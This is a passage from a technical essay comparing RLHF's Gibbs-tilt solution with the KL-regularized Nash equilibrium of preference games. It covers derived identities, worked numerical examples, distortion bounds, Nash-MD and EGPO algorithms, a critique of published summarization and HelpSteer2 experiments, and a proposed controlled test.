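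A neural network is also a restricted class of policies, though far more flexible than these. Even when it can represent the limiting policy, training may not find it. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) note in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the regularized game's objective is nonconvex in a network's parameters, so convergence to the equilibrium requires further assumptions. Their guarantee for plain self-play, in which the model trains against its current self, also requires a sufficiently strong penalty, so it doesn't extend to the limit τ → 0. They remove that requirement by adding a second penalty that keeps each policy close to an earlier one.

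## Expected reward and head-to-head wins at the same distance from the reference

β and τ are on different scales, so a fair comparison of the two methods has to use a shared measure, such as KL divergence from the reference policy. If the Gibbs tilt and the regularized equilibrium are different policies with the same KL divergence from the reference, the tilt has the higher expected reward, but the equilibrium wins more than half of their head-to-head comparisons.

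### Two identities

Write q for the Gibbs tilt. The best reply to an opponent who plays π* is π* itself, and any other policy's penalized payoff against π* is lower by exactly τ times its KL divergence from π*. For q, this means

[½ − τ·KL(π*‖μ)] − [P(q ≻ π*) − τ·KL(q‖μ)] = τ·KL(q‖π*).

Replacing P(q ≻ π*) with 1 − P(π* ≻ q) and rearranging gives

P(π* ≻ q) − ½ = τ·[KL(q‖π*) + KL(π*‖μ) − KL(q‖μ)].

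The RLHF objective has the same structure. Any policy's penalized reward falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from q, so for π*

E_q[r] − E_π*[r] = β·[KL(π*‖q) + KL(q‖μ) − KL(π*‖μ)].

When the two policies are the same distance from μ, the last two terms in each bracket cancel. The equilibrium then beats the tilt head-to-head by a margin of τ·KL(q‖π*), while the tilt's expected reward is higher by β·KL(π*‖q). Both quantities are positive whenever the policies differ.

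The first identity holds for any policy q, and the second for any policy in place of π*. The equilibrium therefore beats every other policy that is at least as close to μ, and the tilt has a higher expected reward than every other policy at least as close to μ as the tilt. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove the corresponding equivalence for both methods: a penalized solution also solves the problem with a hard KL limit set at that solution's distance from μ. The first identity doesn't require Bradley–Terry preferences, only that the two players' win probabilities add up to one.

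### The running example at equal distance

With τ = 0.2, the equilibrium's KL divergence from the uniform reference is 0.563 nats. The Gibbs tilt has the same KL divergence at β = 1.74.

| | Gibbs tilt | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A (reward 6) | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| B (reward 3) | 14.7% | 9.9% |
| C (reward 0) | 2.6% | 5.7% |
| Expected reward | 5.40 | 5.36 |
| Wins against the other policy | 49.6% | 50.4% |
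| Wins against the reference | 75.3% | 74.9% |

The equilibrium gives both the best response, A, and the worst, C, more often than the tilt does. It moves 1.8 percentage points of probability from B to A and 3.1 points from B to C. Each point moved changes expected reward by 0.03 in either direction, so the net effect is a loss of 0.04. Because the tilt usually gives A, moving a point from B to A adds 0.44 points to the win rate against the tilt, while moving a point from B to C subtracts only 0.12. The net effect on the win rate is therefore positive, even though more probability moves to C than to A.

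These differences are small. An evaluator would need more than 50,000 comparisons before a win rate of 50.4% was two standard errors above 50%. The differences shrink further when the reward gaps are smaller. With rewards log 9, log 2 and 0 and τ = 0.2, the equilibrium wins only 50.02% of comparisons against the tilt at the same distance from the reference, and the tilt's expected reward is higher by less than 0.001.

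In the last row of the table, the tilt beats the reference μ slightly more often than the equilibrium does, which reverses the head-to-head result. In this example, a response's win probability against μ happens to rise linearly with its reward, so ranking policies by wins against μ is the same as ranking them by expected reward.

The reversal is larger when there are many responses and annotators rarely make mistakes. Suppose the rewards of responses drawn from μ range evenly over an interval so wide that the better of two responses almost always wins. The equilibrium at τ = 0.2 is then 0.88 nats from the reference and wins about 54% of comparisons with the RLHF optimum (the Gibbs tilt) at the same distance. But the RLHF optimum beats the reference about 85% of the time, compared with 81% for the equilibrium. A developer who chose the model that beat the reference more often would pick the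 RLHF optimum, even though it loses to the equilibrium more often than it wins.

### Win probability or reward as the target

Each policy is better on its own measure, so the comparison can't show which measure developers should use. The case for win probability starts from the fact that annotators report which of two responses they prefer. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone is a win rate against a chosen policy (the anchor), possibly after transforming the win probabilities. The paper objects to average reward because real preferences need not follow Bradley–Terry.

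That objection fails when preferences follow Bradley–Terry, because average reward is then one of the permitted evaluations. It equals the average log-odds of winning against the anchor, plus a constant. The argument also doesn't specify which policy is the anchor. The tilt in the table above has the higher untransformed win rate if the anchor is μ, and the equilibrium does if the anchor is π*. For developers who don't know which competitor they will face, the equilibrium guarantees that no policy at the same distance from the reference or closer beats it.

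The case for reward is that the size of a difference matters as well as its direction. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) makes this point about averaging over people. Expected utility averages people's utilities, while the Borda count, which scores a response by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative, first converts each person's utility into a rank among the alternatives. When utilities are roughly normally distributed, this conversion is S-shaped, so very good and very bad responses count for less than in expected utility. Win probability in the preference game similarly flattens large differences.

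Suppose C is dangerous instead of merely poor, and its reward is −20 instead of 0. C already lost nearly every comparison, so the win probabilities barely change, and the equilibrium at τ = 0.2 still gives C 5.5% of the time. The Gibbs tilt at the same distance from μ gives C less than once in 50,000 responses, but as a result it gives A only about 78% of the time. The equilibrium wins 52.3% of comparisons against the tilt, but few developers would accept that many dangerous answers for such a small advantage.

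But comparisons provide almost no information about rewards that extreme. With a gap of 10 between two responses, only about one annotator in 22,000 picks the worse one. With the gap of 23 between B and the dangerous C, about one in ten billion would. Any reward of −20 fitted to a realistic dataset would come from the reward model's assumptions, so the large gaps that make reward attractive as a target are also the hardest to estimate from the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* also warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

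### What annotator noise does to each target

Both arguments rely on quantities that depend partly on the annotators, because comparisons alone can't separate annotators' consistency from real differences between responses.

For a single prompt at a fixed KL divergence from μ, this ambiguity affects the equilibrium but not the Gibbs tilt, because rescaling the rewards only rescales the tilt's β. In the table, the KL divergence is fixed at 0.563 nats and only the reward scale varies.

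| Rewards | Gibbs tilt (A, B, C) | Equilibrium (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 82.6%, 14.7%, 2.6% | 83.4%, 13.1%, 3.5% |
| 6, 3, 0 | 82.6%, 14.7%, 2.6% | 84.4%, 9.9%, 5.7% |
| 12, 6, 0 | 82.6%, 14.7%, 2.6% | 84.5%, 9.2%, 6.3% |

If the scale reflects only how carefully annotators work, hiring more careful annotators makes the equilibrium give the worst response more often at the same distance from the reference, even though the responses haven't changed, which is awkward for a training target.

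Treating reward as utility also has a weakness because it assumes that annotators' errors are equally large for every pair. Suppose A is correct, B contains an arithmetic slip that everyone notices, and C contains a medical error that few annotators catch. The fitted reward will put B far below A and C only slightly below A, even if the medical error matters far more. Expected reward then gives the medical error too little weight, and no choice of β corrects the relative sizes of the gaps. Similarly, if all prompts share one β, RLHF moves the policy further on prompts where annotators are more consistent, whether or not those prompts matter more.

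Noise in preference data can also come from disagreement between annotators. If 95.3% of people always prefer A to B and the rest always prefer B, the win probability is the share of people who prefer A. The reward gap of 3 is then the log-odds of that share, and it doesn't measure how much better A is for anyone. Expected reward is therefore easier to justify when annotators share a view and make errors of similar size, and win probability when they disagree, though it counts mild and intense preferences equally.

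### Populations of differing annotators

Gölz and colleagues study how much welfare an alignment method can lose because it uses only comparisons. Their results concern annotators who each follow Bradley–Terry but have different utilities, so their pooled preferences need not follow Bradley–Terry. For example, if 10% of annotators are indifferent, the population produces the careless labels discussed earlier, which no single set of rewards fits exactly.

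In their model, each user i has a utility uᵢ(y) between 0 and 1 for every response y and prefers y to y' with probability σ(η·(uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y'))). The consistency parameter η is the same for all users. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) A policy's welfare is its average utility over users. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best welfare achievable within the KL limit to the welfare of the policy the method produces from unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always achieves that best welfare.

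The key quantity is

D(η) = (η/2)·(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D(η) | D(η) |
| RLHF | at least about η for large η, at most D(η)² | grows at least exponentially with η |
| Any method, one comparison per user | at least D(η) for many responses | at least D(η) for many responses |

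Nash learning therefore has the best possible worst-case guarantee when each user supplies one comparison. The guarantee holds for any reference policy, any KL limit and any way of choosing the comparison pairs, as long as every pair has some chance of appearing. With a KL penalty instead of a limit, the regularized equilibrium still has at least 1/D(η) of the highest welfare that any policy no farther from μ can reach. If a user picks their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, η is about 4.6 and D(η) is about 2.34, so the equilibrium has at least about 43% of that welfare.

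The proof builds on the fact that no policy within the limit beats the equilibrium. Let π⁺ be the policy with the highest welfare in that range, so that P(π* ≻ π⁺) ≥ ½. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1, straight lines bound the logistic curve:

σ(η·(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η·(L·u − ℓ·v), with L = ¼ and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η.

L is the logistic function's slope at zero, and ℓ is its average slope from zero to η. Averaging over users and responses turns utilities into welfare, so L times the equilibrium's welfare is at least ℓ times the welfare of π⁺. The ratio L/ℓ is D(η). If the function were linear, the ratio would be 1 and there would be no distortion.

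A simple example shows why no method can do better. Let η be 4.6. Suppose 2.3% of users have utility 1 for a special response and 0 for all others, while everyone else has utility 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. Every pair of responses then splits the population evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.023 and the others about 0.010, but this difference can't be detected from single comparisons by separate users. The pooled preferences follow Bradley–Terry with equal rewards, so both penalized methods return the reference policy. This loss comes from the data and doesn't depend on which of the two objectives is used.

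RLHF's additional loss comes from fitting one reward to preferences that don't follow Bradley–Terry. Munos and colleagues prove that the best Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the comparisons, but it may get the win rates between particular pairs of responses wrong. The fitted rewards therefore rank responses by Borda count, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

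Gölz and colleagues use this in an example with three responses, a, b and c. Most users like c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly every comparison involves c, and the minority sometimes picks b over c. This is enough to give b a higher fitted reward than a, although about 73% of users prefer a to b. The reference policy almost never gives c, so a suitable KL limit effectively leaves only a and b to choose from. RLHF almost always chooses b, and the resulting welfare is exponentially lower than a's. If the two responses in each pair shown to annotators aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded even at a fixed η.

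Exact Bradley–Terry preferences rule out this failure. The fitted reward would then agree with the direct comparison and rank a above b, whichever pairs annotators saw. Without a penalty, RLHF and Nash learning would choose the same response and share the bound D(η). The exponential result also relies on comparison pairs that differ greatly from the reference policy's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion is under a KL limit when the reference policy supplies the responses, so the known separation in that case is much weaker.

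When all users have the same utilities, the ranking of the two methods reverses. With utilities 1, ½ and 0 and η = 6, the population produces exactly the preferences of the running example. Welfare is then expected reward divided by 6, so the Gibbs tilt has the highest welfare of any policy at its distance from μ. Its welfare is 0.900 and the equilibrium's is 0.893, a loss of less than 1%, although D(6) would allow a loss of about two thirds. The distortion results therefore support Nash learning as protection against disagreement among annotators, but they don't show that it achieves higher welfare when a single Bradley–Terry model describes everyone.

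*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (2026) argues for the Nash approach using axioms from social choice theory, which specify how a fair voting rule should behave. It proves that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, another name for the unpenalized game's equilibrium, while the Borda count still fails key axioms when regularized. Conflicting human values also motivate this paper. Under exact Bradley–Terry preferences, the Borda and majority rankings both match the reward ranking, so much of the contrast between the two voting rules disappears. The KL-regularized equilibrium can still violate Luce's choice axiom, which the Gibbs tilt satisfies.

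How much of the worst-case loss occurs in practice depends on how much users disagree. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that if nearly all members of a group share a favorite response, and the KL limit permits always giving it, then a policy that no allowed alternative beats within that group has a distortion close to 1 there. They also propose a method that gives different users different policies, based on groups that may overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare from held-out ratings. The distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 for their method. Both numbers are modest, and tailoring policies to groups removed most of the loss, though a choice among four coffees is very different from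 the output of a language model.

Collecting different data can also help. Halpern and colleagues describe results for simplified models in which two comparisons from each annotator are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population, but one is not. Developers could then directly optimize average utility or a more egalitarian measure. The time an annotator takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel, which can't be determined from the choice alone.

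## Which fixed point training methods reach, and what experiments have found

The Gibbs tilt, the fixed-opponent optimum and the regularized equilibrium are exact solutions to three different objectives. Which one a training run approaches depends on where the opponent's responses come from and on how the loss uses each comparison. In published experiments, how close the run gets to a solution seems to matter at least as much as which solution it approaches.

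### Same reward model, different solutions

RLHF often trains the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. The exact solution for both this method and DPO is the Gibbs tilt. Offline IPO learns from a fixed collection of comparisons, and its exact solution is the fixed-opponent optimum. Online IPO uses the same squared loss but samples both responses from the policy being trained. Calandriello and colleagues prove that its average update points in the same direction as a self-play step in the regularized game. That update is zero only at the regularized equilibrium.

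A developer can use any of these methods with the same ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on the same annotations. Maximizing r leads to the tilt, while self-play with σ(r(y) − r(y')) as the payoff for each pair of responses leads to the equilibrium.

Whether sampling responses from the current policy leads to the equilibrium also depends on the loss. Online DPO samples pairs the same way as online IPO, but under Bradley–Terry the Gibbs tilt is still a stationary point of online DPO. At the tilt, the win probabilities implied by DPO's policy match the annotators' for every pair, so the average update is zero whichever pairs the policy produces. IPO's solution does depend on the pairs.

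### One step of Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD for the regularized game. It is a form of mirror descent, a method that improves a payoff while penalizing the distance moved in each step. Each step has three parts, where πₜ is the current policy and η is the learning rate.

First, mix the current policy with the reference:

π̃ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ)·μ(y)^(ητ).

This geometric mixture averages log-probabilities, so it shrinks the differences between log-ratios by a factor of 1 − ητ. Next, compute each response's win probability against the mixture, P(y ≻ π̃ₜ). Finally, reweight the mixture:

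πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̃ₜ(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π̃ₜ)).

Munos and colleagues use the learning rate ηₜ = 2/(τ(t + 2)), starting from t = 0. In the first step ητ equals 1, so the mixture is μ and the new policy is the fixed-opponent optimum. In the running example at τ = 0.2, that policy produces A 80.2% of the time, B 16.5% and C 3.4%. In the second step ητ is 2/3, and the mixture produces A 51.6% of the time, B 30.4% and C 18.0%. Against this mixture, A wins 72.7% of comparisons, B 34.8% and C 10.5%. To get the new policy, each response's probability in the mixture is multiplied by the exponential of η ≈ 3.33 times its win probability, and the results are normalized. This gives A 82.6%, B 13.8% and C 3.6%. The third step gives 83.6%, 12.6% and 3.9%, and later steps approach the equilibrium at 84.4%, 9.9% and 5.7%.

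The convergence proof shows that every step satisfies

KL(π*‖πₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ητ)·KL(π*‖πₜ) + 2η².

Mixing with the reference produces the factor 1 − ητ, and 2η² bounds the error from taking a step of finite size. The proof can drop another term, ½ minus the penalized payoff of π* against the mixture, which is never positive because no policy beats π*. With a constant learning rate, the bound levels off at 2η/τ. The decreasing rate lets the bound keep shrinking and gives the O(1/T) guarantee.

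### What changes in a language model

The guarantee assumes exact probabilities for every response. For language models, Munos and colleagues use a sampled version, Nash-MD-PG, which takes policy-gradient steps and keeps the weight λ on the reference fixed. At λ = 0 the method is self-play, and at λ = 1 the opponent is always the reference.

Any fixed λ above zero changes the solution. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the trained policy is then the best reply to the mixture rather than an equilibrium itself, and that the mixture is a regularized equilibrium with τ replaced by τ/(1 − λ). The table shows the trained policy in the running example at τ = 0.2.

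| Weight on the reference, λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equilibrium) | 84.4% | 9.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.125 | 84.4% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 84.0% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| 0.75 | 82.8% | 13.5% | 3.7% |
| 1 (fixed-opponent optimum) | 80.2% | 16.5% | 3.4% |

The solution barely moves when λ is small, but moves much of the way toward the fixed-opponent optimum when λ is large. A language model can't sample from a geometric mixture of whole responses, so Nash-MD-PG also approximates the mixture by combining the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different opponent. Munos and colleagues leave the effect of this to future work.

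Pásztor and colleagues change the order of play instead. In their Stackelberg game, a leader answers first and a follower sees that answer before trying to beat it. If both players have τ = 0.2 and a uniform reference, the leader in the running example answers A 86.0% of the time, B 8.0% and C 6.0%. This is close but not equal to the ordinary equilibrium.

### Faster algorithms and moving references

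Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO; Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) computes each update twice. The first uses win probabilities against the current policy and produces a provisional policy. The second starts again from the current policy but uses win probabilities against the provisional one. With exact updates, the KL divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step, at least as fast as (1 − ητ)^T. Noise in the estimated win probabilities leaves a residual error but doesn't slow the convergence.

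The theorem limits the learning rate to at most 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With three responses and τ = 0.2, the convergence bound falls a hundredfold in about 160 steps. But a language model has so many possible responses that the theorem covers only vanishingly small learning rates.

EGPO also changes IPO's loss. For a pair y and y', the target gap in log-ratio is the difference between their win probabilities against a third response from the current policy, divided by τ. Unlike offline IPO's targets, these add up across pairs, so one policy can satisfy all of them. In their theory, Zhou and colleagues draw y and y' uniformly. Uniformly random text would be gibberish, so in practice they sample from the current model at a high temperature, limited to the ten most likely tokens at each position.

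Magnetic preference optimization, the moving-reference method of Wang and colleagues, converges to the unregularized equilibrium. EGPO can approach that equilibrium with a fixed reference and a very small τ. The proximal-point method of Tiapkin and colleagues adds a second KL penalty but keeps the original, so its solution is still the regularized equilibrium.

### Win rates between trained models

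The next table lists win rates from the experiments. Its last column shows whether the two methods would have the same kind of exact solution under Bradley–Terry, ignoring differences in their coefficients.

| Study | Comparison | Win rate of the first | Same kind of solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Nash-MD-PG (λ = 0.125) against RLHF | 59.8% | No |
| Munos and colleagues | Self-play against RLHF | 48.9% | No |
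| Munos and colleagues | Nash-MD-PG (λ = 0.125) against self-play | 59.2% | Nearly |
| Calandriello and colleagues | Online IPO against RLHF | 79.1% | No |
| Calandriello and colleagues | Online DPO against RLHF | 72.7% | Yes |
| Calandriello and colleagues | Online IPO against Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | Nearly |
| Pásztor and colleagues | Nash-MD-PG against RLHF | 60.7% | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Nash-MD against Nash-MD-PG | 70.0–71.2% | Nearly |

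Methods with the same or nearly the same solution differ about as much as methods with different solutions, so a 60% win rate over RLHF is not by itself evidence for the equilibrium. That rate is also well above the 50.4% and 54% calculated earlier for two examples at equal KL divergence, which suggests that something besides the choice of solution contributed to it.

### The summarization studies

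Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Every run started from the same supervised model and took 10,000 steps. The game used a preference model and RLHF used a reward model, both with 3 billion parameters and trained on the same 92,820 human comparisons. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, giving a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points. The policy trained against the fixed reference did worst, winning 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy.

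Munos and colleagues say that it is difficult to compare the game and RLHF fairly because the two used different learned models. At its peak, the preference model agreed with held-out human choices 78% of the time and the reward model 76%. The human comparisons and PaLM 2's judgments may not follow Bradley–Terry. The researchers also chose the KL coefficients separately, 0.05 for RLHF and 0.008 for the game, and matched the number of training steps instead of the KL divergence.

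The runs' scores under the training preference model show that at least two of them did not reach their exact solutions. Each score is a penalized payoff estimated from 1,000 comparisons. By definition, the fixed-opponent optimum has the highest penalized payoff against the reference policy. But the run trained to maximize that payoff scored 0.933, while Nash-MD-PG with λ = 0.125 scored 0.986. Munos and colleagues suggest that the first run may have exploited the preference model by overfitting to the reference policy's summaries. However, that run scored too low against the same policy and under the same preference model, so incomplete optimization or poor generalization to new prompts seems more likely.

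Self-play has the same problem. No policy can have a penalized payoff above ½ against the regularized equilibrium, yet Nash-MD-PG scored 0.547 (margin of error about 0.03) against the self-play run. The O(1/T) guarantee wouldn't have ruled this out even for exact updates, because at τ = 0.008 the bound after 10,000 steps still allows a KL divergence of 12.5 nats.

Calandriello and colleagues used the same kind of models and judge, repeated each method with three random seeds, and trained for up to 30,000 steps. Their design favored the newer methods over RLHF. They picked the RLHF checkpoint by comparing candidates with the supervised model after 10,000 steps, but picked every other method's checkpoint and settings by its win rate against that RLHF checkpoint. This may help explain why online DPO beat RLHF 72.7% of the time, although both methods have the same solution under Bradley–Terry,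 the Gibbs tilt. The two methods also used different learned models, as in the earlier study.

Online IPO's 60.8% win rate over online DPO is the most relevant result for comparing the two solutions. Both methods used the same preference model and selection procedure, and each sampled from its own current policy. However, the preference model wasn't restricted to Bradley–Terry, and the selection procedure maximized wins against RLHF without fixing the KL divergence.

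Calandriello and colleagues also found that IPO's performance falls faster than DPO's as τ rises. They attribute this to IPO's stronger regularization. The two methods' coefficients have different scales, which alone would make IPO's regularization stronger.

### Comparisons from 2025

Pásztor and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators rate responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their RLHF baseline was RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses sampled for the same prompt. Nash-MD-PG beat RLOO 60.7% of the time with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 80.3% with the 1.5-billion model and 82.7% with the 3-billion model.

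This experiment departs furthest from Bradley–Terry. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to each of the five attributes, and each reward counted as one vote for the response it scored higher. They used the share of votes as the win probability, and the resulting preferences were cyclic on 57% of the validation prompts. RLOO maximized the average of the five rewards, but the evaluation used the share of votes. A response can win three votes narrowly and lose two by a wide margin, so average reward and votes can favor different responses even without a KL penalty.

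The runs also weren't matched for distance from the reference policy. Both methods ended up with a KL coefficient of 0.001, but their payoffs were on different scales. At 0.5 billion parameters, RLOO collapsed to a stock refusal to discuss politics. Nash-MD-PG performed best with λ = 0.75, so its exact solution wasn't the regularized equilibrium either.

Zhou and colleagues compared only game-based methods, without an RLHF or DPO baseline. They used a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as the true source of preferences and trained a second Gemma model for ten epochs on prompts about safety. EGPO's two best checkpoints beat the reference in about 77% of comparisons, Nash-MD's in 73% and Nash-MD-PG's in 55%. Nash-MD and Nash-MD-PG are two implementations of nearly the same algorithm, so the gap between them mostly reflects differences in optimization. In small simulations with exact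 updates, Nash-MD-PG converged only when the KL penalty was strong.

Zhou and colleagues found that magnetic preference optimization beat the reference slightly less often than Nash-MD did, but won 50.8% to 53.6% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. They interpret this as a sign of non-transitive preferences. But the results don't form a cycle, because both methods beat the reference. The same reversal also occurs between the Gibbs tilt and the equilibrium in the running example, where preferences are exactly Bradley–Terry.

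### A test that would isolate the difference

None of these four studies separates the effect of the choice of solution from the effects of the quality of the learned models, the distance from the reference and the progress of training. In a cleaner test, the experimenters would choose a reward function r and treat it as the truth. Simulated annotators would follow Bradley–Terry exactly with these rewards, and neither method would depend on a fitted model.

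Both groups of runs could then use the same self-play code with different payoffs, σ(r(y) − r(y')) for the equilibrium and r(y) − r(y') for the Gibbs tilt. As shown earlier, self-play with the second payoff reduces to RLHF. The runs would share a starting model, prompts, sampling and optimizer, although the two payoffs might need different learning rates.

The experimenters would sweep τ and β and compare runs with equal average KL divergence from the reference. Matching the averages is enough because the two identities for expected reward and head-to-head wins also hold when averaged over prompts. If the divergences don't match exactly, the first identity implies that the predicted margin for the equilibrium changes by τ times the remaining difference.

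Experimenters can also check whether a run has converged. For each prompt, they can sample many responses and plot their log-ratios, which can be computed exactly from the trained and reference models' token probabilities. The log-ratios are linear in reward with slope 1/β at the Gibbs tilt, and linear in win probability against the trained policy with slope 1/τ at the equilibrium. A run that fits neither line hasn't reached its solution. Experimenters could also test for an equilibrium by freezing the trained policy and training a new opponent against it. If the opponent's penalized payoff exceeds ½, the policy isn't an equilibrium.

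The reward must take at least three well-separated values on each prompt, because otherwise the two solutions may coincide. A second experiment with only two reward values, with the same gap between them on every prompt, would serve as a control. Both objectives would then have the same solution at equal KL divergence, so any advantage for one method would have to come from optimization.

Knowing r also lets experimenters evaluate with fewer pairs of responses, because they can average the exact probabilities σ(r(y) − r(y')) instead of drawing a vote for each pair. In the running example, this cuts the number of pairs needed to detect a 50.4% win rate by about three quarters, to roughly 13,000. The experimenters could then add preference cycles in controlled amounts and measure how much the equilibrium's advantage grows.
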